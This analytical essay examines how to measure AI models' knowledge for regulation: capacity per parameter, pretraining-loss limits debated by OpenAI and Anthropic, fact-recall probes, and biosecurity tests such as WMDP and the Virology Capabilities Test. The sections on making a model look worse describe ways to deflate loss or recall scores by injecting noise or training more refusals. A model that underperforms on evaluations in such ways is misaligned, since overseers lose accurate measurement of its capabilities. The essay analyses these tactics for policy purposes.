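The entries on exposure and junk matter most for dangerous knowledge, which is presumably rare in training data and surrounded by much other text. How much of it a model retains may depend on how often it appeared and what surrounded it, and neither can be inferred from a parameter count. The label had a large effect even though nobody told the model that the labelled text was valuable.

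A model may also store bits that it can't use to answer questions. In one version of the experiment, each person had a single biography with fixed wording, and the models stored almost as many bits as before. But Allen-Zhu and Li's earlier work had found that models trained this way can recite the text yet answer almost no questions about it, while models trained on many different wordings can answer them. Two models can therefore store similar numbers of bits about the same people even if only one of them can give Anya's birth date.

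### Why another experiment found 3.6 bits

Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, put the capacity of GPT-style models at about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on random strings, which a model can predict better than chance only by memorising them, so every bit of improvement counts as storage. As they added strings, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off, and they took the plateau as the model's capacity. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the estimate only from about 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

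The two teams gave their models different tasks. To reproduce a random string, a model only has to continue it in its original order. The biographies are worded in many ways, so a model has to link six details to a name regardless of the wording. It also has to learn the English sentences, which Allen-Zhu and Li left out of their total. These differences probably account for much of the gap, though the training schedules differed too. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the estimate is 14 billion bits under one definition of storage and 25 billion under the other.

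### One manual among 14 billion bits

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters holds about 14 billion bits. That is enough for about 290 million of the synthetic biographies at 47.6 bits each, though the scheme has only 160 million distinct names. Allen-Zhu and Li believe it is also more than all the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English textbooks, which they estimate at 20.5 billion words and fewer than 14 billion bits. The capacity figure is an extrapolation, since the largest model in their main experiments was 14 times smaller, and the figure for textbooks is a rough guess.

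Suppose a regulator is worried about one manual of 60,000 characters, or about 10,000 words. English text carries roughly one bit per character, according to estimates that go back to Claude Shannon's experiments in 1951, because most letters are easy to guess from those before them. Storing the manual word for word would therefore take about 60,000 bits, or 0.0004% of the model's capacity. The difference between 2.0 and 2.3 bits per parameter, the spread among Allen-Zhu and Li's fullest models, comes to 2.1 billion bits, enough for 35,000 such manuals. The regulator therefore can't tell from total capacity whether the model has stored this one.

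Capacity does set an upper limit. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with fewer than 30,000 parameters couldn't hold the manual. But even models that run on a phone have many thousands of times that number, so the limit excludes nothing a regulator would care about. This is a reason to expect little from the number of parameters, one of the criteria in Annex XIII of the EU's AI Act. (Researchers can also run the calculation backwards and estimate an undisclosed model's size from the obscure facts it recalls.)

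Someone who had the manual could test for it directly by adding up the model's loss over that text alone. If the total were 2,000 bits for this model and 60,000 for a comparable one, this model would almost certainly have seen the manual or a close copy. However, the examiner would need to have the dangerous text. A model that had learned the same procedure from other books might also predict this author's wording poorly, so a high loss wouldn't rule out knowledge of the procedure.

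### Loss as a measure of the whole model

Pretraining loss applies the same arithmetic to everything in a test text, including stock phrases. The loss on each fragment of text is one bit if the model gave that fragment a probability of one half, and three bits if it gave it one eighth. The pretraining loss is the average over the whole text, and lower is better. Perplexity expresses the same measure as roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between, so a loss of three bits is a perplexity of eight.

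Loss also measures compression. A program can use a model's predictions to compress a file, and better predictions make the compressed file shorter. The loss is the number of bits the compressed file needs per fragment.

Average loss covers grammar, style, reasoning and fact together, so it is even less informative than capacity about any one subject. Suppose the 60,000-character manual were part of a test text of a billion characters. A model that had memorised the manual perfectly would need about 60,000 fewer bits to encode the text, which would lower the average by 0.00006 bits per character. Loss might still be useful as a warning that a model has become more capable in general, which is how OpenAI meant to use it.

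### OpenAI's proposal and METR's reading of the data

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that the intelligence of modern AI comes mostly from training a compressor on a very large body of data, and that we should therefore track progress in compression. He proposed "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, that developers would commit not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of a milestone was a successor to today's method of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning.

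*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at about 0.68 to 0.70, but wrote that he doesn't know what they will be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A limit on loss would be set at a level where something important might happen, which is a much weaker link to harm than the one between blood alcohol and crashes.

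METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the loss figures for the released models among the 13 that OpenAI listed. All were tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

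Several people doubted that the bend in the line means what it seems to. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggested that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. On this view, the steep line is mostly catching up and may not continue. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape is an artefact of measurement, partly because the test sample consists of code and recent models train more heavily on code. The post adds that OpenAI admits the sample is small.

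Two combined capability scores stayed on their earlier trends while loss departed from its own, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on a METR note of 5 December. METR's researchers hypothesize that the gap arose because models differ in how much they gain from producing more text before they answer, which loss doesn't measure.

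Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and was far more capable. Loss then fell quickly without a matching jump in the capability scores. Whatever the explanation, a given drop in loss doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in capability.

### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which published Anthropic's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thought it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit: it misses whatever reinforcement learning adds, developers can manipulate it, and a cap on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

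His evidence for the first drawback compares loss with Anthropic's own capability index, which combines many test results into one score. The scores appear in 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report, and the losses beside them in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese one:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
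| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which OpenAI trained heavily with reinforcement learning. Between GPT-4o and o1 the index rises by 15.5 points and the loss stays where it was. GPT-4.5 is a more awkward case for a regulator. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped it and let o3 through, although o3 scores 12 points higher. Anthropic's own models show the same pattern, since Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal losses and score 130, 133 and 140.

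The index belongs to one of the parties to the argument, and a different mix of tests would give different gaps. But only an unusual mix would put GPT-4o level with o3, and Pachocki doesn't dispute the general point. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four challenges that he raised himself, including that loss doesn't reflect advances outside pretraining. The others are that laboratories' figures are hard to compare, that loss is far removed from tests anyone can act on, and that nobody knows how low it can go.

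In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress a loss limit would miss. He fitted a formula to 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, predicting each model's score on another combined index from its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best such models overall. About 52% of the progress (95% interval 35% to 75%) therefore came without any improvement in loss.

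If the result carries over to the leading companies, a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, and one reason for doubt is that companies under a cap would put more effort into everything the cap leaves out. The estimate also means that the models allowed under a fixed limit would become more capable every year.

### Comparing laboratories

Published losses are usually averages per fragment of text, and companies cut text into fragments differently. Suppose two models each compress a passage of 1,000 characters to 1,000 bits. One cuts the passage into 250 fragments and has a loss of 4 bits per fragment, while the other cuts it into 400 and has a loss of 2.5. They predict the passage equally well, but a threshold covering models with a loss below 3 bits per fragment would include only the second.

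Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models use many more fragments per word than OpenAI's, so a naive comparison would place Anthropic's models closer to any limit. Three OpenAI employees replied that the company wasn't making a specific proposal and that the adjustment isn't hard. They are right about the adjustment, since dividing by characters instead of fragments gives both models in the example a loss of 1 bit. Ivanov made a similar correction.

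The choice of test text is harder to settle. Each company has so far used its own data and units, and *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that only the shapes of the two curves can be compared. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could easily assemble a shared test set. Ivanov's results give this some support. He measured loss on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, and the choice made little difference to his main estimate, which also weakens the objection to OpenAI's use of code. Estimates from individual collections of text agreed less well, so a shared test set would need to be broad.

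### Making a model look worse

A developer subject to a limit based on loss would want its model to seem a worse predictor than it is, which is easier than making it seem a better one. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model never outputs the letter Z, so it assigns Z a probability of zero. The loss on an event of zero probability is infinite, so a single Z in the test text would make the model's average loss infinite, even though the model could still be extremely capable.

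Any auditor would notice that, but a developer could use a milder version, such as replacing a tenth of every prediction with random noise. The correct fragment would then get about nine tenths of its former probability, which raises the loss by about 0.1 in natural logarithms or 0.15 in bits. On either scale, that increase is larger than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in OpenAI's figures, yet the model's first choice of fragment would nearly always stay the same. The developer could remove the noise before deploying the model.

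凤凰网 reports Kaplan's view that changes to the training method could worsen the loss figure with almost no harm to the model. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors should read the training programs and data, and train the model a little further to bring out any ability the company has hidden. They admit that some cases would remain unclear, because a company might have good reasons to train its models to predict several fragments at once or to fill in gaps, and either change could affect the loss. Davidmanheim, who otherwise criticizes the proposal, thinks loss is still harder to manipulate than most alternatives. That may be true of accidental distortion, but he concedes that loss offers little protection against deliberate sabotage of the figure.

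### The pull towards reinforcement learning

Kaplan also objects that a cap could make development more dangerous. He expects companies barred from lowering their loss to put more effort into reinforcement learning, where he sees a greater risk that models learn unintended behavior. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the practice tasks in which models earn rewards, and 凤凰网 reports that the company has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes Anthropic's related concern that laboratories could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models.

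Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had raised the problem of better training methods two days before Kaplan's reply. They argued that unless the limit also covers research into training methods, unused discoveries would pile up, and a company that broke the agreement or a rival that stole the discoveries could then advance very quickly. They also think it plausible that further training alone could turn today's pretrained models into an AI that outperforms human AI researchers. That AI could probably build still more capable ones despite the cap.

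They support the proposal anyway. They think a partial measure is still worth having unless it displaces better ones, and that a build-up of unused methods does net harm only if the harm from the later acceleration outweighs the benefit of the delay. They would prefer a version that also restricted research into better pretraining.

Kaplan's alternative is closer to Pachocki's than some headlines suggested, since Pachocki had asked for "other measurements" from the start. Kaplan would keep loss and add three measurements: the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. All three would be harder to measure than loss, and none would have a ready-made unit as loss does. Larsen and colleagues make their support conditional on a reasonable third party judging compliance, and Pachocki didn't propose one.

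## Fact-recall probes

Counting correct answers is the most familiar way to measure knowledge, and unlike loss, it can be limited to one subject. A fact-recall probe is a question with one checkable answer that a model must give from memory, such as "When was Hunan Normal University founded?" (1938). With enough of these questions, an examiner can report the share a model answers correctly, a measure any legislator would understand.

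### From a sample to a total

The method works like an opinion poll. The examiner defines a set of facts, draws a random sample, turns each sampled fact into a question, grades the model's answers and uses the score to estimate how much of the whole set the model can recall. If the set contains 40,000 facts about baking and the model gets 100 of 200 randomly chosen ones right, the best estimate is that it can recall 20,000.

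Chance affects which facts end up in the sample. For a score of p on n questions, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p at 0.5 and n at 200, the margin is 0.069, or about 7 percentage points either way, so the baking estimate is 20,000 give or take 2,800. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so reducing it to 2.6 points takes 1,400 questions, and reducing it to one point takes about 9,600. If a legal limit is set at 50% on 200 questions, a model that could answer 46% of the whole list has about a one-in-seven chance of reaching it. A sample of 200 also has only a 1-in-200 chance of including any particular fact, so it would almost certainly miss the one baking step that a model always gets wrong.

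The formula assumes a random sample from a known population, and real question sets only approximate this. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) restricts one of its tests to short, stable answers that Wikipedia supports, because models have probably seen Wikipedia in training. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of questions that each have a single indisputable answer and were chosen to be hard for GPT-4. A score of 40% on such a set doesn't mean a model knows 40% of any other body of facts. Some of SimpleQA's official answers were also wrong, and *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) offers 1,000 cleaned questions instead.

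Nobody has a list of hazardous knowledge to sample from. Experts wouldn't agree on which facts belong, some of the relevant skills are unwritten, and some harmless-looking facts may have uses that nobody has noticed. A complete list would also be close to a weapons manual, so its owners would have to keep it secret, and outsiders couldn't check whether a sample represented it fairly.

Experts can still write 200 good questions about a dangerous subject, but the 7-point margin of error would then cover only the chance variation from choosing among similar questions, not how poorly those questions might represent the subject. Examiners also usually rely on published answers, so a perfect score would mostly be evidence of knowledge that falls under California's exclusion for public information.

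### Seven tiers of obscurity

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (April 2026), Bojie Li, chief scientist of Pine AI, tried to estimate models' undisclosed parameter counts from the facts they recall. Li reasoned that a model may be able to work out the answer to a physics problem, but it has to store the founding year of a town in Maine because it can't work that out. Each parameter holds only a few bits, so the number of obscure facts a model recalls puts a lower limit on its size.

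Li's 1,400 questions fall into seven tiers of 200. GPT-5 wrote 401 of them, mostly easy ones. Another 557 come from Wikidata, a public database, and 345 ask for a named computer scientist's field and one piece of evidence, such as a paper or a co-author. The remaining 97 are mostly handwritten. A question's tier depends on which of six reference models, ordered by increasing size, answer it. For example, a question belongs to tier 3 if the third model answers it and the second doesn't.

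| Tier | Reference model that answers it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Capital of Norway (Oslo) |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5, 7.6 billion | Composer of the *Enigma Variations* (Elgar) |
| 3 | Qwen 3, 32 billion | Founding year of Hunan Normal University (1938) |
| 4 | Qwen 3, 235 billion | Founding year of Lawrence Heritage State Park (1980) |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5, about 1 trillion | Founding year of Eliot, Maine (1810) |
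| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, undisclosed | Founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia (2006) |
| 7 | None | Country of Tadekho Hill (Canada) |

Li calibrated the test on 93 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and count. They range from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. After he had removed 89 faulty questions, the average score across the tiers, A, followed this line:

A = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀ N

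where N is the number of parameters in billions. Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points. The R² of the fit is 0.910, which means that size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores.

Li inverts the formula to estimate a model's undisclosed size. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, which corresponds to about 4.7 trillion parameters. The 90% interval runs from 1.5 trillion to 15 trillion, and the calibration set has few models near that size. Such an estimate is too rough for a legal limit, but it could alert a regulator when a company's declared parameter count is wildly wrong.

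Part of the good fit comes from how Li chose the questions. He dropped about 15% of the candidates because a smaller reference model had answered them and a larger one hadn't, which favours questions that larger models get right. But most of the 93 models weren't used to select questions. Scores on SimpleQA, which Wei and colleagues didn't design to measure model size, also correlate closely with size (R² = 0.904, though on only ten models).

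The estimates for particular models are much less reliable. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, re-examined Li's first version, which subtracted points for wrong answers. They flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter of the questions about researchers, many of whom share a name with someone else. They also found that Li's program raised negative tier scores to zero, although his paper said it didn't. Correcting both problems cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. The new figure is well below the original 90% interval, which started at 3.2 trillion, because the interval allowed for scatter among models but not for the choice of scoring rule.

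Li replied that he had produced the paper, code and data with AI agents in about four days, and conceded that the method can't yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The figures above come from his revised version, which drops the penalty for wrong answers and reports ranges.

### Recall stands still while reasoning improves

Li found that models of a given size don't recall detectably more facts than they used to. This finding held up in every check that Sturb and LawrenceC tried, and it matters more to a regulator than the size estimates. In the revised version, which covers 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the estimated gain at fixed size was 0.13 percentage points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33. Other researchers had estimated that models' general ability per parameter doubles every three and a half months. If recall had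 improved at that rate, it would have gained about 1.3 points a month.

Li ran the same calculation on the scores that developers had published for other tests:

| Test | Models | Gain at fixed size, points a month |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 10 | 0.03 |
| MMLU (examination questions in many subjects) | 30 | 0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version with more reasoning) | 25 | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science problems) | 30 | 1.99 |

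Among models of the same size, GPQA Diamond scores have risen by about two points a month, or 24 points a year, while recall of obscure facts has stayed about the same. The true gain in reasoning could be smaller, because developers choose which scores to publish and some may have trained their models on material that resembles the test. But the contrast fits the evidence that pretraining loss also doesn't reflect gains in reasoning.

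Suppose a developer releases a new model with 30 billion parameters every spring. The recall score would hardly change, so each model would stay on the same side of a legal limit, while each became better at working through scientific problems with the facts it had. If the danger lies in that kind of help, it would grow while the count stood still. Models that appear together can differ in the same way. OpenAI's Pro versions, which it designed for harder problems, recalled only about one point more than the ordinary versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. (For GPT-5.4 the difference was 5.5 points.)

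Larger models recall more facts, so a general recall score contains some information about progress, but it is a poor guide to what a model knows about any one subject. Li's results suggest that models learn a fact when many documents state it, not merely when its subject is famous. For example, thousands of texts name a well-known bridge, but few give its opening year. For the most prominent institutions and places in Li's sample, models got names right 73% of the time and years right 47% of the time.

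Rankings also change from field to field, so a regulator worried about virology would need questions about virology. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put 6,000 expert-level questions on 42 topics to 36 models for Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI systems. Claude 4.1 Opus ranked first in law, software and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science.

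### What a model stores and what it says

A correct answer is good evidence that a model has learned a fact, but a model that doesn't answer may have learned it too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% on Li's probes, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. By Li's formula, those scores imply about 1.1 trillion parameters for the older model and about 50 billion for the newer one. But the older model declined to answer 15% of the tier 5 questions, while the newer one declined 85%. The questions cover harmless facts, such as the founding year of a town in Maine, so these refusals presumably reflect caution about being wrong.

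Li attributes most of the 21.5-point difference to this caution, assuming that Sonnet 4 knows at least as much as its predecessor. He acknowledges that nobody can observe this directly. A company could bring a model below a legal limit by training it to say "I don't know" more often, but someone with access to the parameters could probably undo that training.

*Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* (2024) compared 31 models and found that models with only pretraining consistently recalled more facts than versions further trained to follow instructions. Large models also recalled far fewer facts when the prompt included examples that contradicted what they knew.

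*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to separate facts a model lacks from facts it has encoded but cannot access. One such fact was that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A fact counted as encoded if a model that had read the original article up to where the fact appears usually supplied it, either by continuing the text or by answering a question about it. A fact counted as known only if the model usually got each of four ordinary questions right. Two asked for the fact in its original direction (where did Oasis first play?) and two in reverse (which band first played at the Boardwalk?).

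The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95–98% of the facts but couldn't directly recall 26–34% of them. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when asked in the original direction and 74% when asked in reverse. Reversed questions were no harder in multiple-choice form, so models could recognise answers they couldn't produce. Rewording a question had no significant effect on overall performance in any of 104 comparisons, but wording could still matter for individual facts.

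Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if a model passes at least one of two tasks, but as known only if it passes all four, which widens the gap between encoding and knowing. The preceding text may also help a model guess, though the researchers tried to pick facts that were hard to guess. Still, the stricter standard is reasonable for knowledge that somebody wants to use, while the looser one is closer to what a cautious regulator would want to find.

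When reasoning models could think before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with 5–20% of those they hadn't encoded. In Li's comparison of 30 pairs of models with and without reasoning, reasoning added 2.3 points on average, but the effect ranged from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 17. Some of the losses seem to come from more frequent refusals. A recall score, like a count of tacit beliefs, therefore depends on how long the examiner lets the model think.

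Some knowledge stays hidden even after many attempts. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, defined a model's knowledge of a fact by how well it ranks possible answers. They pair every correct answer with every plausible wrong one and calculate

K = (pairs in which the correct answer ranks higher) ÷ (all pairs)

An external ranking uses only the probabilities the model gives to words, which an outsider could in principle see. An internal ranking uses the model's internal calculations. The model has hidden knowledge if an internal ranking gives a clearly higher K than every external one.

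One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. When the candidates were ranked by the probability that the model would write them, "BMW" (which makes an engine called the B58) came first. Only three pairs were in the right order, so K, the fraction of pairs with the correct answer ranked higher, was 0.375. The internal ranking put all eight pairs in the right order.

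Gekhman and colleagues asked three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. For the internal ranking, they trained a simple classifier on other questions to predict from a model's internal activity whether an answer was correct. Its K was on average 40% higher than that of the best external method (57% higher for Gemma and 14% for Llama). For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

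Whether such classifiers detect knowledge is debatable. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that a model's internal activity mainly reflects whether the model is recalling something, and that false answers based on strong associations can arise in almost the same way as true ones. Gekhman and colleagues partly guard against this by comparing rival answers to the same question, including tempting ones such as "BMW". They tested only small models because the method needs many samples.

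A simpler experiment supports the same conclusion. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first fragment of the correct answer and let them continue, as one might prompt a friend with "Edward…" for the composer of the *Enigma Variations*. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers longer than one fragment, depending on the model. A random fragment made the models worse. Because the hint gives away part of the answer, a correction alone doesn't prove that the model had the fact. But the models could also answer most of the corrected questions without a hint in at least some attempts when they reasoned.

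A recall score is therefore closer to a minimum than to a total, and the amount of knowledge it misses varies. If a probe misses far more of what Gemma knows than of what Llama knows, the two models may hold quite different amounts of knowledge even with equal scores. That difference would matter to anyone with the skill to elicit what the probe missed.

### Guesses and silences

Examiners also have to decide what a wrong answer is worth. Suppose a model gets c questions right, p partly right and i wrong, and declines to answer a. Jackson and colleagues report three figures:

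- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, not among all its answers. A model that answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on the other five has a hallucination rate of 100%.

The choice between accuracy and the index reverses some rankings. The wrong answers and some of the indices below follow from the published figures:

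| Model | Correct | Wrong | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | about 49% | about −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | about 31% | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | about 22% | about −6 |

Jackson and colleagues wanted to help customers find reliable models, and their index suits that purpose, but it would be a very poor measure of stored knowledge. Claude 4.5 Haiku scores better on the index than GPT-5 despite recalling less than half as much, and a model that declined every question would score zero and rank fourth out of 36.

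Guessing habits can also change quickly from one model to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% at maximum effort, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, without any loss of accuracy. If both models knew half of 1,000 answers, the older one would give 460 wrong answers and the newer one 255, and the index would rise from 4 to 24.5 although neither knew more. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now lists accuracy and the hallucination rate as separate components of the firm's overall score, so readers can at least see which of them has changed.

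Li's size estimates are just as sensitive to the penalty for wrong answers. With no penalty, GPT-4.1 appears to have about four times as many parameters as Claude Opus 4.7 (2.2 trillion against 538 billion). With a one-point penalty, the estimate for both is 1.2 trillion, and with a two-point penalty, Claude's is slightly larger. All three versions fit the open-weight models about equally well, so the data don't show which penalty is right.

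Subtracting points for wrong answers arguably makes sense when the concern is misuse, since a confident error could ruin a criminal's plan. But under either rule, a developer could lower its model's score without removing any facts. It could lower plain accuracy by training the model to decline more often, or lower the index by training it to guess when it doesn't know.

### Models that can look things up

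SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience both exclude web search because they are meant to measure what a model has stored in its parameters. Many people use models that can search, and what such a model remembers is a poor guide to the information it can provide.

A memory test may rank systems in the wrong order once they can search. Suppose GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku, from the table above, each look up an answer exactly when they would otherwise have declined, and find it nine times out of ten. GPT-5 rarely declines, so its share of correct answers rises only from 39% to about 49%. Haiku declines most of the questions it can't answer, so its share rises from 16% to about 72%. (Both estimates count partly correct answers as declined.) Developers can train a model to search more readily than this, so the real difference could be smaller or vanish. But it would still depend on when each model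 searches, which a memory test doesn't measure.

Memory is still somewhat useful to a model that can search. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model needs enough background to understand a request and its acronyms before it can search efficiently. A baker who has never heard of proofing won't think to look up how long it takes. But this kind of knowledge is usually common, and results on Li's easiest tiers suggest that even fairly small models have a good deal of it.

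A regulator could allow search during the test, but the result would then depend on the search engine, the date and any private documents the user had supplied. A model that was below a limit on its own could exceed it once someone connected it to a good library.

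## Tests of hazardous knowledge

A hazardous-knowledge test is a set of questions on subjects that could help someone cause mass harm, or on safer stand-ins for those subjects. Experts choose the questions by judgement, because there is no list of dangerous facts to sample from. These tests are still the closest thing in use to a count of dangerous knowledge, and AI companies cite the scores when deciding how much protection a model needs. The best-developed tests cover biology.

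### How experts build a test

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes how the company and its outside experts built one such test, the BioKnowledge Proxy. They started from a threat model, an account of the steps an attacker would have to take, and listed the laboratory work that each step requires. They replaced the dangerous organisms with "proxy agents", which have similar properties but can do less harm, and wrote 300 questions about the laboratory work. Some questions require the test-taker to explain why an experiment failed, and others draw on skills that people usually learn by working in a laboratory. Developers of such tests often give the questions to human experts as well, and some use the experts' scores to set a pass mark.

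Using proxies keeps the most dangerous details out of the test, but the results are informative only if models that know the proxy subject usually know the hazardous one too. This is plausible in microbiology, since many techniques work on both harmless and harmful organisms. It would be less plausible for a model whose developer had deliberately removed material on the harmful ones.

### WMDP and the Virology Capabilities Test

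Nathaniel Li and colleagues released the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) in 2024, a public multiple-choice test with 1,273 questions on biology, 408 on chemistry and others on cybersecurity. Researchers also use it to evaluate methods of removing knowledge from models.

The Virology Capabilities Test is harder and more practical. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, developed it with the Center for AI Safety. Virologists wrote and reviewed its questions, which concern virology experiments that have gone wrong and exclude explicitly hazardous material. The July 2026 version has 279 questions, 172 of which require the model to look at an image. Each question offers four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it selects every correct one and no others.

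Meta ran both tests on its Code World Model, a model for writing software, and on three other models that anyone can download. It used only the 101 questions in an earlier version of the virology test that need no image. The margins are 95% intervals:

| Model | WMDP, biology | Virology Capabilities Test, text only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% ± 1.8 | 27.3% ± 7.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3% ± 1.9 | 40.7% ± 8.3 |
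| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2% ± 2.0 | 25.7% ± 8.0 |
| Code World Model | 78.1% ± 2.3 | 23.8% ± 6.2 |

Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b get the same score on WMDP but differ by 13 points on the virology test. A regulator with only the WMDP scores would have treated them as equally knowledgeable.

Part of the difference between the tests comes from their format. On questions with four options and one right answer, random guessing scores 25%, and guessing after ruling out two wrong options scores 50%. Ruling out options takes some knowledge, but someone who asks the model an open question has no list of options to narrow down. When a question lists four statements, one or more of which may be correct, there are 15 possible selections, and with ten statements there are 1,023, so guessing adds very little to the score.

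The stricter format also makes scores look low. Experts average about 22% on the virology test. Suppose every question had six statements and a person judged each one independently. An expert who was right about 77% of individual statements would get a whole question right only about 21% of the time (0.77^6). SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives OpenAI's model a score of about 61%, which on the same assumptions requires 92% accuracy on each statement. The model's score is almost three times the experts', but its accuracy on each statement is only 15 percentage points higher. A legal limit of "twice the expert score" would therefore mean something different under each marking scheme.

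The 61% score covers the full test, including images, but excludes questions the model refused to answer. It is about three points higher than the score of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's previous leading model. SecureBio describes the July version as more "shortcut-resistant", meaning that the right statements are harder to find without the relevant knowledge. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on the old and new versions, so shortcuts probably contributed little to its score, unless the new questions are easier in some other way.

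Many published scores cover only the questions without images. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tested 13 open-weight models on the 107 text questions of the July version. GLM-5.2 came first with 56.4%, and Reflection AI's own model, Beam, tied for third with 52%. For a score near 50%, the usual margin of error is about 9.5 points on 107 questions, compared with 6 points on all 279. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because every model answers the same questions. The text questions also don't test whether a model can interpret images, such as a beginner's photograph of a cell culture that looks wrong.

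### Other tests of biological knowledge and skill

SecureBio has developed several related tests. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers laboratory work with pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use in weapons, while the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers routine techniques that any molecular biologist might use. World-Class Biology asks for written answers that depend on rare expertise. In Reflection AI's version of that test, a jury of three other models grades the answers. The results for the 13 open-weight models were as follows:

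| Test | Questions | Expert mark | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (text only) | 107 | 21.1% | 56.4% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | 31% | 61% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | 33% | 59.3% |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | 14% | 47.9% |

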